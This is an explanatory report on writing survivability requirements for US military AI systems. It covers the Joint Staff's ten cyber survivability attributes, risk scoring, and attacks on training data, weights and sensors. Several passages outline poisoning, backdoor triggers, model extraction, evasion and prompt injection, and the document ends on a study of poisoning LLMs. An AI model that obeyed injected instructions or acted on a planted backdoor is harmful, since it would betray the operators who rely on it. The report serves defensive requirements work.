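# Survivability requirements for AI systems whose data, weights and sensors are under attack

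## What is a survivability requirement, and what can be attacked in a learned system?

A survivability requirement specifies how well a system must keep doing its job while an adversary attacks it, and is set before anyone builds the system. The idea comes from military aircraft, and over the past three decades engineers have extended it to computers and networks. The US Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, now asks the people who write requirements for new weapons to consider ten cyber survivability attributes. Cyber survivability is the ability to prevent, mitigate, recover from and adapt to cyber events that could harm the mission.

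Survivability requirements were first developed for ordinary software, and they mostly assume that an attacker has to break in before changing what the system does. The attacker might steal a password, exploit a flaw in the code or slip a malicious program into an update. That assumption fails for a learned system, in which at least one component gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. Its builders gather training data from outside, and its sensors take in whatever is in front of them. An attacker can therefore influence the system without breaking in, by planting images where the builders will collect them or by changing how a truck looks to a camera.

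### From aircraft to computers

Aircraft engineers developed the concept in response to US losses in the Vietnam War, according to Bryant (2021), in *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability (ACCS)*. The usual definition, which the National Academies' *Future Air Force Needs for Survivability* (2006) takes from a textbook by Robert Ball, is the capability to avoid or withstand a hostile man-made environment. Engineers call the likelihood that a weapon hits the aircraft its susceptibility, and the likelihood that a hit then kills it its vulnerability. The chance of survival follows:

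$$P_S = 1 - P_H \times P_{K|H}$$

Here $P_H$ is the probability of a hit and $P_{K|H}$ is the probability that a hit results in a kill. Kills include "mission kills", in which the aircraft returns without completing its mission. Wilson's *Cyber Survivability*, again following Ball, also lists recoverability, which means controlling damage and restoring capability after a hit.

Bryant applies the same arithmetic to cyber weapons by breaking $P_H$ into steps. The adversary must have a weapon that is searching for the aircraft, find the aircraft in cyberspace, pick a path and launch, implant the malicious code, and trigger it. In a worked example, the mean estimates for those five steps are 79, 64, 65, 66 and 82 percent, and the resulting malfunction has a 90 percent chance of killing the aircraft or its mission. The product is a kill probability of about 16 percent, and a defender can stop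 the attack at any step. Bryant warns that such probabilities are much harder to estimate for cyber weapons than for missiles, and offers the method for comparing fixes, not for predicting losses.

Bryant's definitions assume a break-in. An aircraft "avoids" a cyber hit if nobody gets into its internal systems, modifies them and triggers an implanted malfunction. But if the aircraft finds targets with a learned image recogniser, an adversary can alter the targets so that the recogniser misses them. The mission then fails, yet by Bryant's definition the aircraft has taken no hit, because nobody accessed or modified its systems. A crude calculation that removes the implantation step from Bryant's example and keeps the other numbers raises the kill probability from 16 to about 24 percent. Measures that block implantation give no protection against this attack.

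The founding work on survivability for computers in general was a 1997 report from the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Survivable Network Analysis Method* (Mead, Ellison and colleagues, 2000) gives the institute's definition of survivability as the capability of a system to fulfil its mission, in a timely manner, in the presence of attacks, failures or accidents. SEBoK's *Survivability (glossary)* (2025), part of a standard reference work for systems engineers, still uses this definition. Mead and colleagues assume that no amount of security can guarantee that intruders stay out, so the mission has to survive even if any particular component is lost. A financial system that is down for 12 hours during a hurricane still fulfils its mission if it keeps its data intact and then resumes service, although the same outage on a calm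 day would be a failure.

Mead and colleagues ask for four properties: resistance to attacks, recognition of attacks and damage, recovery of essential services, and adaptation to reduce the effect of future attacks. They treat attacks, failures and accidents together, because operators often cannot tell them apart in time and the response has to work even if nobody finds the cause. This suits learned systems, because when a recogniser misreads an image, the cause may be an adversary, odd weather or ordinary error, and the operator has to respond sensibly in each case.

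A commander who expects to lose some aircraft to physical attack can buy more of them. Joint Staff J6's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) rejects this reasoning for cyberattacks because one exploitable flaw can disable every system with the same configuration. This concern applies to a fleet that runs copies of one trained model, since its configuration is about as uniform as possible.

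### Security, resilience and survivability

The official US definitions of security, cyber resiliency and cyber survivability overlap. In the guide, security is a condition in which an organisation has protective measures that let it perform its mission despite threats to its information systems. Cyber resiliency is an ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to adverse conditions, including attacks. Cyber survivability, as defined above, has much the same meaning for "warfighter systems". The Joint Staff assigns prevention to cybersecurity, assigns mitigation, recovery and adaptation to resiliency, and places both under survivability. Some overlap remains, because the official definition of cybersecurity includes restoring damaged computers.

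The more useful difference is that survivability is judged by whether the system fulfils its mission in time. A system that shuts itself down at the first sign of an intruder and leaks nothing may count as secure, but it has abandoned its mission. A system that recovers from any disruption within five minutes is resilient, but whether it is survivable depends on what happens during those five minutes. Mead and colleagues describe a defensive missile system that an attack has only slowed down. If the target is out of range before the launch, the system has failed, even if its computers work normally afterwards.

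Aircraft engineers use "vulnerability" to mean the inability to survive a hit, but computer security specialists use it to mean a flaw that lets an attacker in, which is closer to what the engineers call susceptibility. Bryant expects neither group to give up its usage.

### The parts of a requirement

A developer can promise survivability in a contract only if a tester can later check it. The Joint Staff therefore asks for threshold requirements, which state the minimum performance a system must show to be accepted. A testable requirement has five parts. The example below, including its figures, is invented. It concerns ordinary software running on a cluster of three servers that passes a brigade's supply requests to its depots.

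| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What must keep working | Delivery of urgent requests for fuel and ammunition |
| Attack condition | What the attacker has already achieved or is able to do | The attacker holds one ordinary user's login and has disabled one of the three servers |
| Metric | What the tester measures | Share of urgent requests that arrive unaltered within two minutes |
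| Threshold | The lowest passing result | 98 percent |
| Verification method | How the tester finds out | A test team plays the attacker for 72 hours while operators send 5,000 requests |

The attack condition distinguishes this survivability requirement from an ordinary reliability requirement. It assumes that an attacker has stolen a login and taken down a server, and the requirement specifies what the system must still do. Somebody also has to decide which functions are essential, in this case urgent requests but not the monthly stock report. A further note from the Software Engineering Institute (2003) likewise separates the requirements for essential services from those for the services that resist, recognise and recover from attacks.

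A requirement is different from a control, which is a specific safeguard, such as encryption or access logging, used as a means of meeting a requirement. For the supply servers, sensible controls might include two-step login and a database copied across all three machines. The developers could install both and still deliver only 60 percent of urgent requests under attack, or they could reach 99 percent in some other way.

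The Pentagon learned this the expensive way. In 2015 its test office reported the same high-risk flaws in almost every system it examined. The Joint Staff's guide blames requirements documents that contained no binding performance thresholds and relied on compliance with a mass of security guidance. It tells requirement writers to keep their statements at a high level, so that developers stay free to meet them with new techniques. (Much of the current work on AI security sits on the other side of this line, including the control overlays for AI systems named in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026).)

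### Training, weights and inference

Writing an attack condition for a learned system requires knowing what can be attacked. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that instructions determine the behaviour of classical software, while data determine the behaviour of a learned component.

Take a program that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. A programmer working with written rules would have to spell out what a vehicle looks like, and a colleague could read the rules and object to them. With machine learning, the developers instead collect a large number of photographs $x_i$ and attach to each the right answer $u_i$, "vehicle" or "no vehicle". They choose a mathematical function $h_\theta$ that turns a photograph into an answer and that contains a great many adjustable numbers, written together as $\theta$. These numbers are the weights.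 Training is the search for weights that make the function's answers agree with the labels:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, u_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong an answer is. The training algorithm computes the loss on some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Then training stops and the weights stay fixed. Inference is the use of the trained model, in which the computer evaluates the function with those weights on a new photograph and outputs an answer. Some systems instead keep training on data from operation, which is called online learning.

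Developers train large language models in stages. They first pre-train a model on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, then fine-tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Different organisations often handle different stages, so the team that fields a system may have received its weights from a supplier and never seen the original data.

A learned component makes mistakes even without an adversary. Delseny and colleagues trace them to three sources: the chosen family of functions may not contain the right one, the training set is only a sample of the world, and the search may stop short of the best weights. The threshold in a survivability requirement has to allow for these mistakes. If the vehicle finder catches 94 percent of vehicles when it is not under attack, requiring 98 percent under attack makes no sense, but 85 percent might be both achievable and useful.

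Attackers can also target parts of the system other than the model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, list five areas open to attack: the learned models, the data, the software infrastructure, the run-time environment and the hardware. They write that attackers' aims are also changing, from gaining access and moving through a network to manipulating the model's output, for instance by slowing it down or overwhelming its operators with false alarms.

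### Attacks by point of entry

The standard vocabulary for attacks on the learned part of a system comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. As in ordinary security, the attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs or extract confidential information. For systems that generate text or images, the report adds a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on use. It leaves conventional cyberattacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies, so requirements based on this report alone would omit those attacks. Requirement writers can most conveniently sort attacks by where they enter, because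 different people guard the data, the weights and the sensors.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, which usually shows up in its normal accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain mark on a vehicle's roof. To plant a backdoor through data, an attacker must influence the training set and later present the trigger to the deployed model, so a defender has two chances to stop the attack. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels. Someone else's process labels the altered examples, so a check for wrong labels may well find nothing.

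An attacker can steal the weights or tamper with them. A thief can copy the file through a conventional break-in, or try to reconstruct the model from outside by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the second method model extraction, and it may also use physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. Sending inputs and studying outputs can also reveal things about the training data, such as whether it included a particular record. Theft does not by itself stop the system from working, but it can harm the mission later because an attacker who has the weights can prepare much stronger attacks of other kinds. Tampering means changing the weights directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. It can happen at a supplier long before delivery, and it can install a backdoor without altering any training examples.

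The main attack at the sensors is evasion, in which an attacker gives a trained model an input made to cause an error. The attacker changes the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, and leaves the training and weights alone. If the attacker alters an object in the scene instead of the digital image, the attack is called physically realisable. The camera still reports the scene correctly, and the error arises in the model. In spoofing, which has no entry of its own in the NIST list, the attacker feeds the sensor a false signal, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation broadcast, that would also fool ordinary software with written rules.

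Two further attacks arrive through normal inputs. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model compute for longer and draw more power, which is a survivability failure if the answer comes too late. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model was only supposed to read. This can work because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. For a system that summarises intelligence reports, the incoming documents are in effect its sensors.

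The attack condition should also state how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. "The system shall resist evasion" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what the attacker knows or can do. A tester could check "The system shall find at least 85 percent of vehicles when the attacker knows the weights and may cover up to a tenth of each vehicle's surface", although a system that meets this requirement may not be achievable.

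Learned systems also have to be verified differently. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Mathematical guarantees exist for narrow cases, such as image changes smaller than a fixed size. Outside those cases, a tester has to attack the system and measure how well it still works, and the result holds only for attacks about as good as the tester's own.

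## What do the ten cyber survivability attributes require, and how are they scored?

The Joint Staff's scheme grew out of recurring flaws that Pentagon testers reported in 2015. *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023), a briefing from inside the Joint Staff, calls them the "dirty dozen". The flaws were well known, and programmes should have fixed them before the tests.

All the tested systems had nevertheless passed their security reviews. A US military system needs an authorisation to operate, which an official signs once the system complies with enough of the applicable security controls. More than 40 departmental instructions dealt with the subject, according to CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity. But programmes had no performance thresholds, no money to adapt later, and no threat information specific enough to justify spending on protection.

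Pitcher asks whether a system with 90 percent compliance is more survivable than one with 70 percent. The answer depends on which risks the official accepted, since the first system's missing 10 percent might include the controls that protect the steering. Late discovery also made the flaws expensive. In figures that Pitcher cites, 97 percent of the cost of rework is discovered after a programme has committed 95 percent of its money.

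In response, the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Joint Staff in 2015 to develop a key performance parameter for cybersecurity, as Pitcher and Andress recount in *Cyber Survivability for Future and Legacy DoD Weapon Systems* (2021). Key performance parameters are the few requirements that matter most in deciding whether a system is worth buying. The Joint Staff added a "cyber survivability endorsement" to the existing parameter for system survivability rather than creating a separate one, so that programme managers would weigh cyber protection alongside cost, schedule and everything else they want from the system. The council in charge of joint requirements approved the work and encouraged the services to offer programmes as test cases, according to slides from NDIA, a defence-industry association.

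The endorsement took effect in 2017. By July 2022 Joint Staff J6 and its colleagues had reviewed more than 340 requirements documents, covering over 200 systems. The analysts checked each document for a risk category, a threat tier, a tailored set of attributes, and an account of how the system would prevent, mitigate, recover from and adapt to attacks.

### The ten attributes

The July 2022 guide sorts the attributes under those four headings, which it calls pillars. It gives model wording for each attribute, which the sponsor (the office that needs the system and writes its requirements) then tailors. The table paraphrases each requirement and the details the sponsor must supply before anyone can test it.

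| Pillar | Attribute | What the system must do | What the sponsor must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | CSA-01: Control access | Admit only identified and authorised people and programs, resist tampering, and restrict physical access | Who may get in, under what conditions, from where and how |
| Prevent | CSA-02: Reduce cyber detectability | Give off as few signals as possible that an adversary could use to monitor or target it | The kinds of signal, the maximum distance or strength, and side effects such as waste heat |
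| Prevent | CSA-03: Secure transmissions and communications | Protect data on the move, with cryptography certified by the National Security Agency | The level and type of encryption |
| Prevent | CSA-04: Protect information from exploitation | Protect stored data from unauthorised reading, alteration and removal, including during development | Encryption of stored data, limits on privileges, and patching |
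| Prevent | CSA-05: Partition and ensure critical functions | Keep critical functions separate, so that losing a lesser one does no significant harm to the mission | The degree of separation and diversity, cloud use, and reserve modes for wartime |
| Prevent | CSA-06: Minimise and harden attack surfaces | Switch off every port, protocol and service that nobody has authorised, and log activity on the rest | Limits on open ports, portable media and maintenance connections |
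| Mitigate | CSA-07: Baseline, monitor and detect anomalies | Keep a list of components by version number, and detect and report anomalies | The types of anomaly, the time allowed for detection, and the means of reporting |
| Mitigate | CSA-08: Manage performance and enable defence | Respond in order of priority, keeping enough function to finish the mission or return; let commanders cut off subsystems | The functions to preserve, their minimum level, and alternatives |
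| Recover | CSA-09: Recover capabilities | Return to a known good condition (a trusted earlier state), at least in part, between missions or within a set number of hours | Speed, order of recovery, and how much function and data must come back |
| Adapt | CSA-10: Actively manage configurations | Keep protection level with the threat for the system's whole life, with a machine-readable parts list for every release | How fast to apply patches, and how to authenticate and verify them |

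Some systems must meet an attribute more strictly than others. Joint Staff J6 contrasts the Navy's Aegis weapon system with the software that books official travel. For Aegis, CSA-01 might limit access to operators with particular clearances at particular consoles in restricted rooms, and require two people to be present for some tasks, none of which the travel software needs.

Joint Staff J6 considers CSA-10 the most critical of the ten. When an adversary builds a better missile, the Pentagon can usually wait the one to three years it takes to design, fund and field an answer. Cyber threats change faster, and each new connection or function gives an attacker another opening. CSA-10 therefore calls for a support team with its own funding, in place before anyone discovers the next flaw.

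*Operationalizing Cyber Survivability Through Requirements Decomposition* (Coen and Benn, 2026) cites a 2025 edition of the guide and lists shorter names for the attributes. For example, CSA-03 is now "Protect Data in Transit", CSA-04 is "Protect Data at Rest", and CSA-05 is "Protect Critical Functions". The new name for CSA-08, "Enable Cyber Defense", omits the management of system performance. This omission is unfortunate because survivability differs from ordinary security in keeping the mission going during an attack, and a busy sponsor may well work from the list of names.

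The model wording is far from a finished requirement. For example, CSA-07 leaves blank how many seconds or minutes the system has to report an anomaly, and CSA-09 leaves blank how many hours it has to recover. An older federal definition in the guide's glossary is stricter. It requires anyone who calls a system survivable to specify the range of conditions, the minimum function afterwards and the longest acceptable outage. The sponsor can specify the function and the outage in the blanks in CSA-08 and CSA-09, but has to turn to the scoring for the conditions.

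### Scoring the need

The risk category, from 0 to 5, expresses how much cyber survivability a system needs. The sponsor derives it from four factors. The levels below follow Pitcher.

| Level | Mission type | Adversary threat tier | Cyber dependency | Impact of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Strategic or national, such as nuclear command | Extreme, such as Russia's SVR intelligence service | Extreme | Catastrophic |
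| 4 | Operational, before or during the first 72 hours | Advanced, such as Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU | High | Severe |
| 3 | Tactical, before or during the first 72 hours | Moderate: persistent, well-resourced attackers at nation-state level | Moderate | Moderate |
| 2 | Mission support, after the first 72 hours | Limited: customised tools and some planning | Low | Limited |
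| 1 | Organisational services, such as accounting | Nascent: little or no organised capability | Very low | Negligible |
| 0 | Not used | Not used | None | Not used |

Sponsors usually know the mission type and the threat tier from the start. They can judge the other two factors, cyber dependency and impact level, only after comparing candidate systems in a study called the analysis of alternatives. Cyber dependency combines connectivity with what the guide calls technical exposure. For connectivity, the sponsor considers which networks the system uses, how often, and what people do with it remotely. For technical exposure, the sponsor considers how well an adversary can know the system, based on who made it, whether other countries have bought it, and whether its manuals have leaked. For the impact level, the sponsor estimates what happens to the mission if an attacker reads, alters or blocks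 the information the system needs to move, shoot and communicate.

Joint Staff J6 offers three methods for combining the four numbers and allows hybrids. The simplest is the high-water mark, borrowed from civilian security standards, in which the highest factor decides:

$$\text{CSRC} = \max(\text{MT},\ \text{ATT},\ \text{CDL},\ \text{IL})$$

Here CSRC is the risk category, MT the mission type, ATT the adversary threat tier, CDL the cyber dependency level and IL the impact level. A balanced scorecard takes more work. The sponsor breaks the mission into functions and information flows, then asks what would reduce the risk to each to an acceptable level, so different parts of one system can end up with different protection. The third method, Delphi, comes from the RAND Corporation. Experts answer questionnaires, see the rest of the group's information and opinions, and answer again.

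In the guide's sample table, a system with mission type 3, threat tier 4, dependency 4 and impact 3 is in category 4, which matches the high-water mark, the highest of the four scores. A strategic system with mission type 5, threat tier 5, dependency 2 and impact 4 is in category 5, which also matches its highest score.

An office-support system has mission type 1, threat tier 1 and impact 1, but a dependency level of 4, presumably because it is on a network. The high-water mark puts it in category 4, but Joint Staff J6 suggests that category 1 could be right, with commercial products and good practice for protection. That seems sensible, since an accounting outage wouldn't lose a battle, but two competent sponsors could then follow the guide and end up three categories apart. The high-water mark also doesn't hold for a system with a dependency of 0, which has no processing, sensors or information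 exchange and gets category 0 whatever its mission.

Pitcher shows a milder case, in which one system scores 4 by the high-water mark and 3 or 4 in the judgement of experts. His advice is "Scrutinize, but don't agonize!", and the guide also puts the process ahead of an exact score. This is reasonable if the score is meant to make a sponsor think about threats early. It is less suitable if a commander wants to compare systems from different offices, whose scores may differ only because the offices used different methods.

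The high-water mark also pushes scores up. If each of the four factors were equally likely to take any value from 1 to 5, independently of the others, 59 percent of systems would land in category 5, 28 percent in category 4, and about 3 percent in categories 1 and 2 combined. Real factors are neither uniform nor independent, but the highest of four numbers still tends to be high. If most of the important systems score 4 or 5, the scale doesn't help much in choosing between them.

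The choice of method also affects accountability. If a system's category is lower than its threat tier, the sponsor has to state in the requirements document that it acknowledges and accepts the risk. Under the high-water mark, the category is at least as high as every factor, so this can't happen unless the dependency is 0. Expert judgement can result in a category below the threat tier, with fewer requirements, but the sponsor then has to accept the risk in writing.

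### From a category to a list of attributes

Every analysis of alternatives must consider all ten attributes. The category then limits how many the sponsor should select, because Joint Staff J6 expects extra attributes to add unnecessary cost.

| Category | Attributes in total | Prevent | Mitigate | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | Probably all of them | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |
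| 2 | 2–5 | 1–3 | Possibly 1 | Possibly 1 | Probably none |
| 3 | 5–7 | 2–4 | Possibly 1 | Possibly 1 | Possibly 1 |
| 4 | 6–9 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9–10 | 5–6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two scoring methods place the office-support system three categories apart. The lower category requires at most three attributes, all of them probably preventive, while the higher one requires at least six. Under the guide, the response to a successful attack on a category 1 system is to replace the equipment. This works less well for a trained model than for a printer, because a fresh copy of the model has the same weights and the same weaknesses.

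The limits also separate attributes that work together. A category 3 system would typically get one of the two mitigation attributes, CSA-07, which covers detection, or CSA-08, which covers keeping the mission going. But the model wording of CSA-08 applies when someone has detected an anomaly or an attack has visibly degraded the system. A sponsor who picks only one of the two therefore leaves either detection or response without a requirement.

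The usual selection in category 4 is a worse fit for learned systems. According to Joint Staff J6, a programme in this category would not normally need CSA-02 or CSA-04, and might not need CSA-08. CSA-04 protects stored data during development and in service, and that data includes a model's weights and the training set once it has been collected. It is the attribute that most directly forbids copying the weights or changing them on disk. A sponsor who knows that a learned system needs CSA-04 can add it, but one who treats the system like any other in category 4 could leave it out without breaking any rule.

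### Measuring the achievement

The risk category records a need, and the guide uses the term "risk posture" for whether the finished system meets that need. A system can have a category of 4 and a posture far below what category 4 requires.

The guide's glossary describes the posture as "measurable and repeatable", but the guide deliberately prescribes no method of measuring it. Joint Staff J6 lists assessment schemes and test guidebooks from the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and several research organisations. It finds that these don't yet provide a measurable posture for the whole department, and leaves a uniform method to a later edition. Other tools help with choosing safeguards. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has mapped the attributes to techniques for cyber resiliency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory has built software that suggests controls for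 each attribute. A sponsor can use these tools to estimate what a design might achieve, but the estimates don't show what the system does under attack.

CSA-10, the most critical attribute, requires a programme to act within a set number of hours after someone identifies that its posture has dropped below the level its category demands. The category is a number from 0 to 5, but posture has no agreed scale. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether a drop has occurred, and so about whether the deadline has started.

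The Marine Corps has done the most concrete work on this problem. Coen and Benn belong to its tactical systems support activity, whose cyber branch tests Marine systems. The branch found that requirements documents across several programmes contained the attributes, but hardly anyone had broken them down into specifications for particular systems and components. Between September 2024 and April 2025, it held a series of meetings with programme offices, engineers and other testers while drafting a guidebook.

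For each attribute the guidebook contains specifications for a programme to adapt, plans for verifying them and metrics. One specification has the system provide a way to shed functions that are critical to neither mission nor safety. In the tailored example, the system does this automatically, in a listed order, within five seconds of detecting a critical overload or a verified cyberattack. A tester can check that with a stopwatch. (The five seconds start at detection, however, so an attack that nobody detects never starts the clock.)

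One programme tried a draft of the guidebook. Its platform was in risk category 3, and it selected seven attributes, the top of the recommended range. The programme took 90 percent of its cyber specifications from the guidebook and tailored them. Each specification had an average of eight verification methods, 82 percent of which also came from the guidebook. Programme offices reported more confidence in their requirements and less confusion about what the attributes mean.

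These results show that the guidebook is usable, but not that it makes systems survivable. Both percentages measure how much text a programme reused, and a programme could reuse all of it and still field a fragile system. Coen and Benn, who are assessing their own organisation's product, acknowledge that they have a single case, that the platform is early in development, and that nobody has yet observed the effect on its survivability or cost. The guidebook also contains no numeric thresholds, since acceptable values depend on the system and the mission, so programme managers have to set them. This is probably unavoidable, but it means the guidebook doesn't make the hardest part of writing a requirement any easier.

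### Who can insist on the attributes now

The joint endorsement applied only to requirements that went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process by which the Joint Staff reviewed proposals for major new systems. The Marine programme used a fast-track purchasing route, where the endorsement was never mandatory. Joint Staff J6 could only encourage programmes outside JCIDS to adopt the scheme.

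That process no longer exists. On 20 August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to disestablish JCIDS within 120 days and let the services set requirements again after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The memo, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, also requires the joint council to stop validating the services' own requirements documents, as far as the law permits.

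The attributes are still in use, although the old requirements process has ended. A departmental manual of August 2026 keeps the survivability attribute in effect but leaves endorsement to the services. Cyber survivability is also one of the tenets of the cybersecurity risk management construct that the department adopted in 2025. Analysts outside the service used to read the sponsor's requirements document and could object that the sponsor had scored a system too low or skipped recovery. Now the service that wants the system quickly also decides whether its survivability requirements are good enough. This makes service guidebooks like the Marines' more important, along with the quality of the wording that sponsors copy from the joint guide.

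### What the score means for a learned system

The guide covers AI only briefly, mostly in relation to the dependency level. A requirement for artificial intelligence, machine learning or autonomous operation can by itself result in a high dependency level and raise the risk category. Such a requirement also lets the sponsor estimate the dependency level before the analysis of alternatives.

The early estimate is valuable because the buyer can still choose a system with written rules, or one in which a person does the recognising, and can compare what each would cost to protect. Once a contractor has built a product around a trained model, the buyer has mostly lost that choice.

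A high level is also the right correction because the ordinary questions about dependency would often underrate a learned system. For example, a vehicle finder that runs on a computer with no network connection scores close to zero on connectivity, although anyone who can get in front of its camera can supply it with input. The questions on technical exposure work better because they cover where a technology comes from and how much outsiders know about it, which both apply to a model built on weights that anybody can download. But they leave out where the training data came from, who labelled it, and who could have altered it before training.

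The score is of limited use to a designer, though, because it indicates how much protection a system needs but not where to put it. A model trained on photographs from the open internet and one trained in-house but exposed to enemy camouflage in the field need different safeguards, yet they could have the same dependency level. Under the high-water mark, raising a system's dependency level because it contains a learned component may not change its category either. For example, systems with mission type 4, whose failure would matter most, stay in category 4 when their dependency level rises from 2 to 4.

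The guide's worked example is an off-road vehicle for patrolling Latin American cities in a campaign against drug cartels. The vehicle drives itself, recognises faces, reads licence plates and listens to phones. Learned components perform these functions, or at least would if developers built the vehicle today. The fictional sponsor assigns mission type 4, threat tier 2, dependency 4 and impact 4, and uses the high-water mark to arrive at category 4. It bases the dependency level on the vehicle's satellite and internet links and on how little the cartels know about its internal workings, and its reasoning does not take the learned components into account.

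All ten attributes then appear in the requirements table, with only slight tailoring. None covers the face recogniser or the self-driving function. There is no limit on how often the recogniser may pick out the wrong person when someone is trying to fool it, and no requirement for what the vehicle should do if its cameras can no longer be trusted. Self-driving is mentioned only in the introductory summary. Because of safety and liability concerns, the vehicle must stay in constant contact with its operators and local cyber defenders. This precaution is reasonable, but it is in tension with CSA-02, under which the vehicle should give off as few signals as possible, and the table doesn't set which takes priority.

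The vehicle must also wipe its classified material, and if necessary its entire system, when it loses contact and is in immediate danger of crashing, theft or destruction. The same perception software that drives the vehicle would presumably judge whether a crash is imminent. A false alarm while the vehicle is out of contact would then end the mission, even if no attacker had broken into the system. A useful requirement would cap the rate of such false alarms under attack, but the example does not include one. The model wording also has four blanks for deadlines and minimum function, and the sponsor has filled in only one, which requires recovery within 24 hours.

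Joint Staff J6 intends the attributes to be independent of any technology. Sponsors may extend them, and for AI systems they need to, because the standard wording leaves several gaps. The parts list in CSA-10 covers hardware, software, firmware and open-source modules, but doesn't mention datasets or weights. The sample anomalies in CSA-07 are configuration changes, slow processing, loss of function and other signs of a cyber event, and a recogniser that confidently misidentifies a truck may show none of these. The hardening in CSA-06 covers ports and removable media, but a camera must take in input from its surroundings to be useful. The guide also assumes that cyber functions either work or fail, with no gradual decline in between, which poorly describes a component whose accuracy can fall from 94 percent to 70 percent.

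### Threat tiers from 2021

The five threat tiers are based on a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and on advisories that US security agencies published between April and July 2021. Tier 1 attackers exploit known flaws and have little organisation. Tier 2 attackers can also exploit unknown flaws and use some customised tools. Tier 3 attackers develop their own malware and reach more isolated networks. Tier 4 attackers combine several intelligence sources in long operations. Tier 5 attackers stay hidden in their victims' networks and have shown that they can get in through suppliers, as Russia's SVR did through the network-management company SolarWinds.

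AI models can now find and exploit software flaws, which undermines part of this tier system. The tiers combine technical skill with organisation and resources. That made sense in 2021, because anybody able to discover new flaws and write custom tools probably had a budget and a staff. A small group with a capable model may now manage some of what used to distinguish tier 2 or 3. The upper tiers look less affected, because a model doesn't obviously provide agents inside a defence contractor, a stock of stolen technical documents, or the patience to stay in a network for a year. The most likely effect is that the lower tiers move closer together, although how far is a matter of judgement.

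This matters most for systems at the bottom of the scale. An accounting tool that scores 1 on every factor needs one to three attributes, probably all preventive. If its realistic threat tier is now 3, the high-water mark puts it in category 3, with five to seven attributes and possibly a requirement to recover. The patrol vehicle would stay in category 4 even if the cartels moved from tier 2 to tier 3 or 4, because its mission type already puts it there. The standard text for category 4 assumes an adversary as capable as the GRU. Deadlines may need more revision than categories. If attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack sooner, the number of hours a sponsor writes into CSA-10 ought to come down, even for important systems.

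The scheme has some protection against becoming outdated. The standard text for every category assumes that the threat will grow, and for the higher categories Pitcher expects programmes to request classified threat updates yearly or quarterly. He also wanted the unclassified material renewed annually. Sponsors who follow this advice instead of treating the 2021 descriptions as fixed can account for much of how AI has changed ordinary hacking.

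All five tiers describe people who break into networks, a problem that updating the tiers won't fix. A militia with no hackers belongs in tier 1, but it may still be capable of poisoning or evasion, and those could be the attacks that matter for a learned system. A sponsor would do better to write a separate threat statement for the learned component that states what the adversary could get into the training data, whether to assume it has the weights, and what it can place in front of the sensors.

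## Can a requirement keep poisoned data out of training?

A requirement can stop an intruder from changing training data after the builders have collected it. It can do much less about data that an attacker poisoned before the builders collected it, because the builders, who are authorized to add data to their own store, then add the poisoned data themselves.

Three of the ten attributes seem to apply. Suppose the team behind the vehicle finder keeps 50,000 labelled aerial photographs on a guarded server. CSA-01, on access control, stops an outsider from logging in and swapping the photographs. CSA-04, on stored data, also covers an employee who is allowed to view the photographs but not relabel them. Neither stops a bribed labeller who has permission to relabel, or a poisoned picture posted online a year before the team downloaded it.

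The third attribute is CSA-10, with its parts list. The Joint Staff J6 wording leaves datasets off that list. If the sponsor adds them, analysts can at least find every system that used a dataset later found to be bad. But an entry such as "web crawl, March 2026" covers a vast number of pages by unknown writers, and analysts still can't tell whether any of those pages are poisoned.

### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

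*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged the view that large language models were fairly safe from poisoning. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share of the training data, typically about 0.1 percent. Large models looked fairly safe because 0.1 percent of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. The paper was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

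The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, so larger models got more. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

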